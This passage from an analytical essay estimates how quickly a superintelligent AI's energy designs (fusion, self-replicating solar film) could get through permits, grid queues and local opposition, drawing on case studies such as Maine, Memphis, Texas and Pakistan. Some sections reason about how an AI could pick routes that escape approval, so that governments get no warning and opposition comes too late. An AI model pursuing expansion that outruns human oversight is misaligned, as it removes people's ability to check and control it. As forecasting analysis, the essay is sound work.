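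The by-product rules mostly set the level of safety a plant must achieve and leave the engineering to the applicant. The law firm Morgan Lewis considers them less prescriptive than reactor licensing and expects them to make projects less risky to finance (*NRC Proposes Regulatory Framework for Fusion*, 2026). According to Foley & Lardner's *From Patchwork to Framework*, an applicant still has to describe its radiation safety programme, its emergency procedures and how it will track tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen that many designs use as fuel.

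Congress backed the NRC's choice in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The NRC published its detailed proposal in February 2026, took comments until 27 May and has until the end of 2027 to finish the rule. Helion got its state licences without waiting for the rule, but until it is finished, investors can't be sure what requirements the next plant will have to meet. Finishing it won't end the uncertainty, because President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 started a review of nearly all the NRC's requirements, including the by-product rules. The NRC went ahead with the fusion proposal first because it was already under way and would reduce regulation.

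The same order gave the commission 18 months to decide on applications to build and run new reactors. If Vogtle's permission had taken 18 months instead of 66, and everything else had taken as long as it did, the project would have finished four years earlier but still taken nearly 14 years.

Britain, like the United States, regulates fusion more lightly than fission, and it decided to do so somewhat sooner. Its Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants from the site licence that fission plants need and leaves them to the agencies that already oversee pollution and workplace safety. Since two countries with different legal systems reached much the same answer, the lighter treatment more likely reflects the physics of fusion than lobbying by the industry.

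### Waiting for the grid

Connecting to the grid may take a fusion developer longer than getting a safety licence. According to July 2026 figures from Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, reported by the American Public Power Association, projects totalling 2,061 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the American grid. That was 10% less than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 at the end of 2023. The median project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it. Getting from the first request to a working plant took more than five years.

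By comparison, plants completed between 2000 and 2007 needed less than two years, according to PV Tech's *US grid connection backlog, dominated by solar, grows to 2.6TW in 2023*. The wait may now be getting shorter. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks the queues, puts the median at 4.8 years for projects that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

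That time includes building the plant and any new lines, so not all of it is institutional. The rest is slow partly because most projects in the queue to connect aren't serious, not mainly because engineers are slow. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and 75% had dropped out. More than 40% withdraws even after signing an agreement. Whenever a large project leaves, the operator may have to recalculate what the others need, which slows the queue. An AI could speed up the recalculation, but it could not make a developer in another county decide sooner whether to build a solar farm. The operator could do that by charging more for a place in the queue.

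Getting permission takes up an even larger share of the time for new long-distance power lines. Developers proposed SunZia, a line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and started building it in September 2023. Most of those 17 years went into finding a route that federal land agencies, the military, two states and the landowners would accept. The developers planned to finish construction in about three years, so permission would account for roughly 85% of the total, compared with 31% at Vogtle. A reactor needs only one willing county, but a single refusal anywhere along a line can force the planners to change the route. To get quick results, an AI would put its power plant close to the customers or on the site of an old plant.

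### How rival generators fought a line in Maine

Owners of existing power plants rarely have a vote on a new power source, but they can still do a lot to oppose it, as a dispute in Maine shows. Central Maine Power, the state's largest utility, planned a 145-mile line to bring hydroelectric power from Quebec to customers in Massachusetts. The company had its main state and federal permits and began building in January 2021. The imported power threatened the income of existing plants in New England, so three of their owners, NextEra, Calpine and Vistra, paid for a campaign to stop the line by referendum. NextEra alone gave about $20 million.

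The line's backers spent even more, bringing the total for both sides to over $90 million, a record for a Maine referendum. In November 2021 about 59% of voters chose to ban the line, and construction stopped. The developers sued. In August 2022 Maine's highest court held that the state could not apply the ban retroactively if the developers had already done substantial construction in good faith. A jury decided unanimously in April 2023 that they had, and work resumed that August. The line went into service in January 2026. Its estimated cost had risen from about $950 million to about $1.5 billion.

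NextEra could also delay the line through its Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire, which needed a new circuit breaker before the line could safely run at full power. NextEra and the developers argued over the work until February 2023, when federal regulators ordered NextEra to do it.

The incumbents lost in the end, but the referendum halted construction of the line for 21 months, during which their plants faced less competition. It is uncertain how much of that delay was due to their campaign spending. Many residents disliked the utility and did not want a corridor through the forest, so they might have voted the same way after a cheaper campaign. The side with more money also lost the vote. The line survived in court because of the construction already done. An AI that could build quickly would reach that point sooner, perhaps before its opponents had collected enough signatures for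 a referendum.

### Three timelines for the fusion design

These cases allow an estimate of how long the fusion design would take to become a working plant. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to be easy to change. On day one, an AI hands over a complete and correct design. Its owners need four years to build a prototype and one year to run it. A grid agreement takes three and a half years, and the state and county permits, which take less time, can be obtained during that period. Investors then need six months to commit their money. The commercial plant takes six years to build, the same as the well-run reactor in the study by Forsyth and colleagues.

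Under today's rules, the owners apply to the grid operator for a connection in year three, before the prototype works, much as CFS did for its ARC plant. They get the connection agreement halfway through year seven and financing at the end of that year. The first plant starts running after 13 years.

In the next case, everyone who has a say, including investors and the grid operator, agrees on the day they are asked. The prototype and the plant still take as long as before, and workers build the grid connection at the same time as the plant, so the total is 11 years.

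The time that automated construction would save is harder to estimate. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculate that automation and better site management could cut the cost of a containment building by about a third, but they give no figure for time. Suppose that robots do half of the construction work four times as fast, which is roughly the gain from working day and night instead of 40 hours a week. The other half, such as waiting for parts and testing systems, takes as long as before. By the speed-up formula, construction then takes 62.5% of its former time.

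| Stage | Today's rules | Every permission at once | Permission plus automated construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the prototype | 4 years | 4 years | 2.5 years |
| Run the prototype | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Further wait for agreements and money | 2 years | 0 | 0 |
| Build the first plant | 6 years | 6 years | 3.75 years |
| **Total** | **13 years** | **11 years** | **7.25 years** |

For this first plant, robots would save nearly twice as much time as unlimited consent. This result depends on the owners submitting the grid application early. If they waited until the prototype worked, the first plant would take 15 years, and unlimited consent would save four of those years. A referendum like Maine's could add almost two more years. If construction went as badly as it did at Vogtle, permission would hardly matter.

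The prototype is less clearly necessary than it appears in the table. If everybody trusted the AI's calculations completely, they could skip it, and with automated construction the first plant would be running in less than four years. So distrust accounts for part of those first five years. The owners might still choose to build a prototype, because they would rather discover a mistake on a small machine than on one that cost billions.

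Consent matters much more once the first plant works, because later plants don't need a prototype. Under today's rules, each later plant would take ten years, four for agreements and money and six for construction, so immediate consent would save 40% of the time. If robots cut construction to 3.75 years and the rules stayed the same, agreements and money would take more than half of the total. Institutions would then delay the thousandth plant, and any change in the world's energy supply, more than they delayed the first plant.

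## How fast institutions have moved under pressure

The estimate of 13 years for a first fusion plant assumes that today's rules stay in force. Governments can change or suspend rules, and in an emergency they have sometimes done so within weeks. Four well-known cases give an idea of how far institutional delay can shrink:

| Case | Usual time | Time achieved | What changed | Who could change it |
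|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna's Covid vaccine, 2020 | About 10 years (previous record: 4) | 11 months | Gaps between trials, wait for factories, final review | US drug regulator and health department |
| Wilhelmshaven gas terminal, 2022 | Several years | 10 months | Environmental assessment, public comment, appeals | German parliament |
| French reactors after 1974 | 6 to 8 years to build one (United States) | 5 to 6 years for the early ones, with dozens under way at once | Separate decisions on each plant's design and funding | Prime minister and state utility |
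| American test reactors, 2025–26 | Over 2 years for a construction permit alone | 13 months from order to chain reaction | Review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | President, through the Energy Department |

### The vaccine that still had to wait for trials

The American company Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. It took nine weeks to make the first doses and begin testing them on people. The trials took another 37 weeks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, after reviewing the results in 18 days. An ordinary review takes most of a year.

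If the FDA had authorized the vaccine on the day Moderna applied, the company would have saved 18 days out of 342. Most of the remaining time went into the trials. The last trial had 30,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. It could not end until enough volunteers had fallen ill. In the end, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had caught Covid, so the vaccine prevented 1 − 11/185, or about 94%, of cases. The trial took only four months because the virus was spreading so quickly.

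Yudkowsky would count much of this as "bureaucratic time", and he would be partly right. The FDA required about two months of follow-up after the second dose to look for side effects. Some researchers wanted to infect vaccinated volunteers on purpose, which would have shown whether the vaccine worked with far fewer people, but no regulator relied on such a trial in 2020. As with the fusion prototype, the length of the test depended partly on nature and partly on how much evidence officials wanted.

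Most of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel. A company normally waits for one trial's results before paying for the next, and expands production only once it knows the vaccine works. The US government promised Moderna about $2.5 billion for development and advance orders, so the company could make millions of doses that it might have had to throw away.

The speed also gave opponents an argument, and many people refused the vaccine because they thought it had been developed too quickly. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of research on vaccines of the same type. Its secretary had campaigned against vaccines for years, so the speed of development in 2020 was at most part of the reason.

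### A gas terminal in ten months

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany got about half of its gas from Russia and had no port where ships could deliver liquefied gas. Three days after the invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced plans for two terminals. The first, a floating one at Wilhelmshaven on the North Sea, opened on 17 December.

A special law that took effect on 1 June made this possible. It let the authorities skip the environmental impact assessment for a floating terminal if that would help avert a gas shortage. It cut the period for public objections to a couple of weeks and sent lawsuits straight to the highest administrative court, with no further appeal. Contractors started driving piles in early May, before parliament had voted.

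However, permits were not the main reason Germany had no terminal before the war. Planners had been interested in Wilhelmshaven since the 1970s, and the energy company Uniper shelved a later plan in 2020 because too few customers wanted the gas. In 2022 demand was certain and the state chartered the ship. The ship was the most complicated part and had been in service since 2018, so the contractors only had to build a jetty and a pipeline.

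The government met more resistance once the emergency had eased. In 2023 it extended the law to a terminal on the holiday island of Rügen. Residents protested, and the resort of Binz sued and lost.

### How France built fifty reactors

France depended heavily on imported oil when the price quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer committed the country to nuclear power without a vote in parliament. The state-owned utility EDF ordered nearly identical reactors in series from one supplier, which had licensed the design from Westinghouse. By 1990 France had more than 50 reactors, and they produced about three quarters of its electricity, up from less than a tenth in 1973.

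France did not build any single reactor especially fast. Two early ones, at Gravelines and Dampierre, each took about five years from the start of construction to the first electricity, only a year less than the well-run American project in the model by Forsyth and colleagues. France saved time by making one decision for dozens of plants and then building them in parallel. A decision like Messmer's would do more to spread an AI's reactor than a fast licence for the first plant.

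Local people had limited power to stop the programme. A demonstrator died in 1977 during a protest against a reactor at Creys-Malville. In 1981 the newly elected president, François Mitterrand, cancelled a plant planned for Plogoff in Brittany after years of opposition from residents.

### Test reactors by the Fourth of July

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to authorise three advanced reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality by 4 July 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026). A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself without an outside source of neutrons. The department could authorise these test reactors itself, so the developers did not need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission had taken more than two years to give another company, Kairos Power, a construction permit for a test reactor.

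Four reactors reached criticality in time. According to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026), Antares, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy succeeded in June, and Aalo Atomics followed at 12:20 a.m. on 4 July. The Department of Energy reports that Aalo had broken ground only eight months earlier. According to *The Race to Criticality* (2026), by the blogger genathekernel, Deployable assembled its one-megawatt reactor in Houston and drove it to Idaho in a pickup truck.

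Many people in the industry had thought the deadline impossible, so meeting it is good evidence that a determined president can speed up a first test, but it is weak evidence about power plants. Aalo's reactor ran at zero power, meaning it sustained a chain reaction but made practically no heat. Valar went furthest, using power from its reactor to run a single Nvidia chip. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) calls what comes next "the hard part". Aalo still needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authorisation before it can sell electricity from its commercial model.

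Critics fear that the haste will weaken safety and environmental checks, according to OKDiario's *The U.S. is rushing a fleet of new nuclear reactors* (2026). They may be wrong, but the reactors have run for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to tell. The scheme would also do little for a fusion prototype such as SPARC, which already avoids reactor licensing.

### Turbines without permits in Memphis

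Some companies start without waiting for permission. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in June 2024. It ran as many as 35 gas turbines without air permits, according to International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, from the opponents' lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center, reports that thermal images from April 2025 showed more than 30 turbines running, which contradicted the mayor's account. The next day hundreds of people came to a public hearing, and everyone who commented opposed a permit.

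In June 2025 the lawyers gave notice that they would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and xAI then removed the unpermitted turbines. On 2 July the county health department approved 15 permanent ones. The Tri-State Defender reports that the department found xAI had met all applicable regulations and that the turbines would have pollution controls. Environmental groups appealed (Wittenberg, 2025, *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*), by which time xAI had been using its computers for a year.

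The company did much the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, for its next data centre, Colossus 2. This time, the state regulator told xAI in July 2025 that turbines would need no permit if they stayed on trailers and left within 12 months, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The NAACP sued in April 2026, when it counted at least 27 turbines. By July there were 59, according to *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

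The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case because the US military uses xAI's models. The judge refused and wrote that she did not consider national security relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. On 30 October she also ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" exempt from permits, regardless of what the state regulator had said. She had not yet decided whether to order xAI to stop using them while the case continues, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

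Fines may not deter a company in this position. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $3.4 million a day if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation. SpaceX plans another data centre, in Texas, that will cost $24 billion (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*). If such a centre lasted five years, each idle day would waste about $13 million of its cost. Building first and paying fines later could therefore make commercial sense, even for a company without a superintelligent AI.

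But xAI could do this only because gas turbines are standard products that fit on a trailer. Nobody can rent a fusion reactor. Even turbines are getting scarce, so a developer who avoids the wait for a grid connection may still have to wait for a manufacturer. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some large turbines at more than five years.

### The pause in Texas

A government can also use its emergency powers to stop projects. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid. Large customers were asking to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and data centres accounted for about 90% of that total, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The order in effect paused all approvals until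 the audit was complete. The state's chief utility regulator had already said that much of this demand would never arrive.

On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found some permits were still being issued, and that the agency shut down its automated filing system. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep data centres on hold until legislators passed new laws. The agency resumed its reviews on 16 November, before the grid operator had published its findings. SpaceX's $24 billion project apparently got the first permit.

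Developers now have to plan for a new governor in January who may impose another pause. This uncertainty can do more damage than the eight-week environmental pause did. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advises lenders to allow for open-ended delays. It adds that a data centre with its own generators and no grid connection may fall entirely outside the governor's August order. Kern finds that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have their own power and a customer. A pause meant to protect the public may therefore lead to more private gas plants like those in Memphis.

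Texas is usually friendly to industry, and Abbott had welcomed AI companies, so the pause shows how quickly local opposition can change a politician's position. The board of Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, also voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in Data Center Dynamics' *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

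### Driverless taxis, one city at a time

Regulators have allowed driverless taxis in small steps, with no emergency to hurry them. In 2009, Google began testing the cars that became Waymo's, with a person ready to take the wheel. Waymo opened rides without a driver to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It has offered them in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, and by November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

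Lack of permission probably didn't make the first 11 years so slow. Arizona's governor invited companies to test there in 2015 with very few conditions, but Waymo needed five more years before it was ready to carry the public without a driver. Once the cars worked, the service spread quickly. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, which means they doubled roughly every seven months. Yudkowsky's picture of regulators holding back a true self-driving car for years looks too gloomy for a service with a safety record.

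California issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one and carrying paying passengers. The state makes these decisions, so cities have little say. San Francisco objected to a large expansion of robotaxi service in August 2023 and lost, and some officials in San Diego are now asking the state for more control. In October 2023, a car belonging to Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis a year later, while Waymo kept operating.

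Gradual permission works for taxis because a company can add a hundred cars at a time, an official can take them off the road overnight, and each stage produces evidence for the next. A county board can't approve a tenth of a power station as a trial, and a single large plant produces evidence slowly. Gradual permission therefore suits the hundredth plant of a design better than the first.

### Which conditions an AI's invention would meet

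Most of the fast energy and vaccine projects had a visible emergency, one authority that could overrule the others, and public money that removed much of the risk. The American test reactors had a political deadline instead of a visible emergency, and a small test needs much less public agreement than a power plant.

An emergency would not normally make a better reactor urgent, because the people who would benefit from it already have electricity. A war could create such an emergency, as could an industrial boom in a rival country of the kind Binder describes. But urgency can also work against an invention. The vaccine was the remedy for the virus people feared in 2020, whereas Texans who feared blackouts and water shortages blamed the data centres. If the public came to fear AI in the same way, people might see an AI-designed reactor as part of the danger.

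Whether one authority can overrule the rest depends on the country and the step. An American president can have the Energy Department authorise a test reactor, but he cannot order a county board to approve a site, and the Justice Department could not get xAI out of a lawsuit. The AI's developers would have better prospects in a centralised country like France in 1974, or in one where parliament can pass a law for a single project, as Germany's did.

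Money should be the easiest condition to meet. A government that wanted the reactor could guarantee its sales, and a rich AI company could pay for the plant itself. The plant would still need a site and a safety licence.

In the fast projects, officials were also approving something fairly familiar, an advantage that an AI's invention might lack. Germany hired an existing ship, and France bought a licensed design. One of the American test reactors resembles research from the Cold War, according to genathekernel. The Covid vaccine was of a type no regulator had licensed before, but thousands of people had taken it in trials before anyone authorised it. Officials judging a radically new reactor would have neither a familiar design nor a trial of that kind, so even a friendly government might hesitate.

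If a government did for fusion what Germany did for gas, it would need only three months for the agreements and funding that now take four years for each plant after the first. Each of these later plants would then take just over six years instead of ten at the present speed of construction, or four years with automated construction. But the government would have to keep this up for hundreds of plants, and a single emergency might not last long enough. In France and Germany, the backlash also fell more on later projects than on the first.

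These cases are well known because they were fast, so they are weak evidence of how often an emergency speeds institutions up. In November 1973 President Nixon responded to the same oil crisis as Messmer by asking for the time needed to bring a nuclear plant into service to be cut from ten years to six, but American plants took longer instead. SuedLink, a power line from Germany's windy north to its industrial south, is still behind schedule despite the country's gas emergency. Its planners originally promised it for 2022 and now expect it in 2028.

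## Whether the AI could choose a power source that meets fewer obstacles

A fusion plant needs a county's approval, a grid connection and billions of dollars before it produces any power. A superintelligence asked to supply cheap power would know this before it began designing, so it could look instead for something that people can buy in small units and put on their own roofs.

### Why small units spread faster

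Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, call a technology "granular" if it comes in small, cheap units and grows by adding more of them, and "lumpy" if its units are large and indivisible. They measured how long various energy technologies took to go from 1% to 50% of their markets, and found that those with cheaper units usually got there sooner. But unit cost explains only 22% of the variation in speed. Cars, for example, are fairly small units but spread slowly, because roads and towns had to change too.

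In data on 350 electricity projects, larger hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants tended to have worse cost overruns, while larger solar and wind farms tended to have smaller ones. A huge solar farm is still assembled from small standard parts, so its builders have usually made and corrected the same mistakes before.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that small units make planning quicker, because many people each make a simple decision. They did not measure how long permission takes, but the reasoning is sound. If a county board turns down ARC, nobody gets its 400 megawatts, whereas a householder who turns down solar panels doesn't stop the neighbours from installing them. Small technologies are politically weaker in that their supporters are scattered. Politicians have also often preferred large projects, which show voters that something is being done.

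### Simple designs and local adjustments

Size is only part of the explanation. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) reviewed published estimates of how fast low-carbon technologies get cheaper with experience. It compared 12 technologies and traced the differences to design complexity and the need for customisation, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020).

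In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with the journalist Roberts, Schmidt judges a technology's complexity by how many other components have to change when an engineer changes one. A phone can take a bigger battery of the same voltage without trouble, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart. Customisation is easier to judge. A solar panel looks much the same in India and Switzerland, while the design of a power station that burns plant waste depends on which waste is available locally. Solar panels rate low on both complexity and customisation, and nuclear plants rate high on both.

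A simple product can still have a complicated manufacturing process, and Schmidt thinks the complexity helps. Making a solar panel takes hundreds of steps, and a factory can try out an improvement to any of them almost immediately. A reactor designer with a better idea has to wait for someone to order the next reactor.

Malhotra calls the scheme a heuristic, so it cannot predict how fast a new invention would spread, but it helps show which disadvantages an AI could remove. Complex designs improve slowly because engineers find them extremely hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, and a superintelligence might simulate them far better. The need for customisation would be harder to remove, because part of it comes from the law. IIT Delhi lists nuclear power among the technologies that need significant adaptation to each country's regulations. Even if an AI could prepare a version for every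 country in a day, each country's regulator would still have to review it.

Schmidt mentions small reactors as a way to make nuclear power less complex. NuScale tried this and still faced years of federal review. A power source can escape most approvals only if it is so small and safe that nobody thinks of licensing its site.

### Pakistan's solar boom

Solar panels spread across Pakistan in about three years. The country had rolling blackouts, and electricity prices had risen 155% since 2021, according to Renewables First's *Chinese solar panel imports to Pakistan are soaring this year* (2025). Chinese factories were making more panels than they could easily sell. Payne Institute's *Pakistan’s Solar Surge* puts the cost of rooftop solar power at roughly 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, while businesses and larger households paid 10 to 18 cents for grid power. In 2024 Pakistan imported 17 gigawatts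 of panels, twice as much as the year before.

Between the financial years 2023 and 2025, Pakistanis installed 27 gigawatts of solar power on and around their own buildings, which equals the capacity of all the country's working gas, coal and oil plants, according to PV Tech's *Pakistan added 27GW of distributed solar in 2023-25 as consumers move off-grid*. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so they can't generate as much as those plants could. But their annual output still rose by 36 terawatt-hours, about what ten plants like ARC would produce if they never stopped. Ember's *The solarisation of Pakistan’s energy economy* estimates that such panels supplied 28% of the country's generation in 2025, up from 10% two years earlier.

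Few of the buyers needed anyone's approval. The World Economic Forum (2024) says the shift happened "largely without active political will". Owners who wanted to sell surplus power to the grid needed a net-metering agreement, but only 1% of grid customers had one in June 2025, according to pv magazine's *Pakistan blocks retroactive export rate cut in net billing shift* (2026). Owners without an agreement used their power themselves.

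Ember attributes part of the growth to government policy, specifically low import taxes and generous payments to early adopters. A government that wanted to stop the boom could have taxed imported panels. The government therefore still had a veto, but using it would have meant acting against millions of customers.

The grid companies soon lost money. Their sales fell by 3.2 billion kilowatt-hours in the financial year 2024, which cost them about 101 billion rupees and raised the price for other customers by 0.90 rupees per kilowatt-hour, according to Geo News' *Bulk of rooftop solar prosumers to continue benefiting from net metering*. Much of the cost of a grid stays the same however little power it sells. In Pakistan, this includes capacity payments, which power stations receive for being available. As customers leave, those who remain have to cover these costs, and their higher bills give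 them a reason to leave too. Officials projected that the annual loss could reach 545 billion rupees by 2034.

In February 2026 the regulator cut what new solar owners receive for surplus power from about 26 rupees per kilowatt-hour to about 11. It also tried to apply lower rates to existing contracts, but Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif overruled it after a public backlash. New connections now need the regulator's agreement, and utilities must refuse them where local solar capacity has reached 80% of a transformer's rating, according to Geo News' *No more net metering as govt shifts to net billing* (2026). These rules give owners a reason to buy a battery and sell no power. By November, a minister had acknowledged that households had in effect built their own generation system, and the government was looking for ways to finance it, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan seeks financing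 for household solar revolution* (2026).

The power companies in Maine could pay for a referendum because there was a single transmission line to stop. In Pakistan there was no single project to sue or vote down, and the rules changed only after the solar panels were on the roofs. This is good evidence that a cheap, small power source can spread faster than institutions respond, even in a country whose electricity system is deeply in debt.

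However, the panels were an old invention. Schmidt said in the interview with Roberts that solar was once the most expensive way to generate electricity, and that German and Spanish subsidies paid for much of the early growth that made it cheap. An AI could shorten that early period by designing a better panel, but somebody would have to build the factories, each of which needs a site and permits. Still, a factory needs approval only once to make millions of panels.

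### A solar system that lasts one year

Damon Binder's estimate of yearly doubling assumed today's technology. In June 2026, he examined how fast such a power source could multiply if robots did the work. He looked for the solar power system that could reproduce itself fastest within the laws of physics.

He measures this by energy payback time, which is how long a power system must run to produce the energy that was needed to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than they supply the energy for new ones. If the payback time is *T* and all the energy goes into more panels, the fastest possible doubling time is

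ln 2 × *T*,

or about 0.69*T*. Today's large solar farms take about a year to pay back their energy, so they could double in no less than eight months or so, even if everything else were free.

Most of the material in a present-day solar panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder reasons that when the number of panels doubles every few months, each one only has to last long enough to help build more, so he designs everything to last one year. His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines unroll over the ground and pin down with steel staples. Inside it are two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well. Batteries that turn rust into iron and back again supply power at night, and aluminium cables carry power 1,000 kilometres. The whole system takes about 10 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

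The factories need energy too. A factory that runs for decades adds little to the energy cost of each panel, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have not made many panels yet. If *g* is the growth rate per day, Binder's limit becomes

10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1.

Here 10.4 is the payback time in days, and 154 reflects the energy tied up in factories and machines. The solution is a growth rate of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. If the factories were as heavy as today's, it would be about a month.

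The result depends on some large assumptions. Binder allows for decades of engineering progress, which a superintelligence might achieve much sooner. Nobody yet makes perovskite cells of this kind at scale, and researchers have run the proposed battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, not a year. Binder also had the AI model Claude estimate how long robots would need to build each factory. Its estimates were two to three weeks for most and up to five for an aluminium smelting cell, which nobody has tested.

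He also assumes that there will be as much robot labour as the work requires. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) tentatively estimates that robots able to build more robots would at first double in number about once a year, and notes that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. So for the first few years, a shortage of robots would probably hold back the solar power system far more than its payback time would.

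Binder thinks a fission reactor could also, in principle, produce as much energy as was spent building it within days to weeks. He leaves fission out because reactors are large and slow to build, and the energy spent on them yields nothing until they are finished. He expects fusion to be even worse and considers it speculative. One physical reason, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power*, is that fusion fuel releases less power per unit volume, so a fusion reactor has to be larger than a fission reactor of the same output. The association represents the fission industry, so it has an interest in saying this. In any case, Binder rejects fusion because of construction time, apart from any delay in getting permits.

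### What a wait for permission would do

Binder tests how delays from loading, storage or transport at each step between the mine and a working solar field would affect growth. Physical processing takes only a day or two, so a delay of a few days per step matters more than the processing time. Even with 12 days per step, the system doubles within about a month. But his model allows no time for buying land, getting planning consent or fighting lawsuits.

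His method can be extended to cover a wait for permission. Suppose that finished panels sit in storage for *D* days until officials approve the site. The energy spent on them could otherwise have gone into panels that were already producing, and over *D* days that output would have grown by a factor of e^(*gD*). The limit is then

(10.4*g* + 154*g*²) × e^(*gD*) = 1,

again leaving out the smaller delays in processing and construction.

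| Wait for each new field | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 13 days |
| 30 days | 24 days |
| 6 months | 63 days |
| 1 year | 100 days |

With a one-year wait, a redesign that halved all the energy the system needed would cut the doubling time from 100 days to 84, while halving the wait would cut it to 63. This supports the sceptics' claim that permission becomes the main constraint once the technology is good enough. But even with a year's wait for every field, the system would double more than three times a year, much faster than any economy has ever grown. To prevent an industrial boom, officials would therefore have to refuse permission rather than just delay it.

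The owners could avoid the wait by applying for land before they made the panels, much as CFS applied early for its grid connection. But if the system doubled every two weeks, it would double 13 times in six months. An application that took six months would therefore have to cover about 8,000 times as much land as the owners were already using, and few planning boards would readily approve that.

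The most serious omission is the amount of land the film would need. By Binder's figures, supplying 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now, would take 0.3% of the world's land, an area a little smaller than Spain. After six more doublings, or about three months at 16 days each, the film would cover almost a fifth of all land. People live on, farm or feel attached to much of that land. They would also have reasons to object to the film, since the film for the first 18 terawatts would contain about 1.1 million tonnes of lead and wear out in a year.

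The 1,000-kilometre cables are a problem too. The shorter SunZia line took 17 years to get from proposal to construction. Wilson and colleagues write that small technologies may depend on infrastructure that requires central direction, such as long-distance transmission. An AI could avoid the need for the cables by putting the factories next to the panels, which would also reduce Binder's doubling time from 16 days to 10. It would then need a large, sunny and nearly empty region with a willing government, and a few deserts might qualify. A pilot field of one square kilometre would have to double about 19 times to cover an area the size of Spain, and until the last four doublings it would occupy less than a tenth of that area. Serious opposition might therefore come only in the last few weeks.

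### Whether fusion is a fair test

Fusion supports the sceptics' case better than almost any other power source an AI might choose. The estimate of 13 years for the first plant is reasonable if the AI has to deliver fusion, but it is little guide to how long an AI would take if it only had to deliver a lot more energy.

An AI that falls back on solar panels already on sale has not got a new invention past any institution. But if the AI redesigned the panel to halve its price, that would be a new invention, and Pakistani households could buy it from the same shops. A cheaper panel would help less where solar is a poor substitute. A crowded northern country with dark winters might need a compact source that runs day and night, and that source would need the approvals that fusion requires.

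Binder calculates that an automated economy burning fossil fuels and running its factories at emergency rates could double in about seven months. Free energy would shorten the doubling time only to five and a half months, because the supply of steel and machine tools would then limit growth. A superintelligence that wanted to expand industry quickly would therefore have little reason to spend years licensing even a perfect fusion reactor when it could start with gas and solar power. Governments that relied on the reactor's approval process for warning could get none before the expansion began.

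## Whether an AI could persuade the people who decide

An AI that designs a cheap solar film still needs somebody's land, and one that designs a fusion reactor needs approval from a county board, a safety regulator and a grid operator. If the AI keeps to the law, persuasion is its main way of getting these permissions sooner. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about an AI's power to manipulate people, there was little evidence of how an AI compares with a skilled human persuader, but there is now a good deal, at least for written conversations.

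### AI against debaters and canvassers

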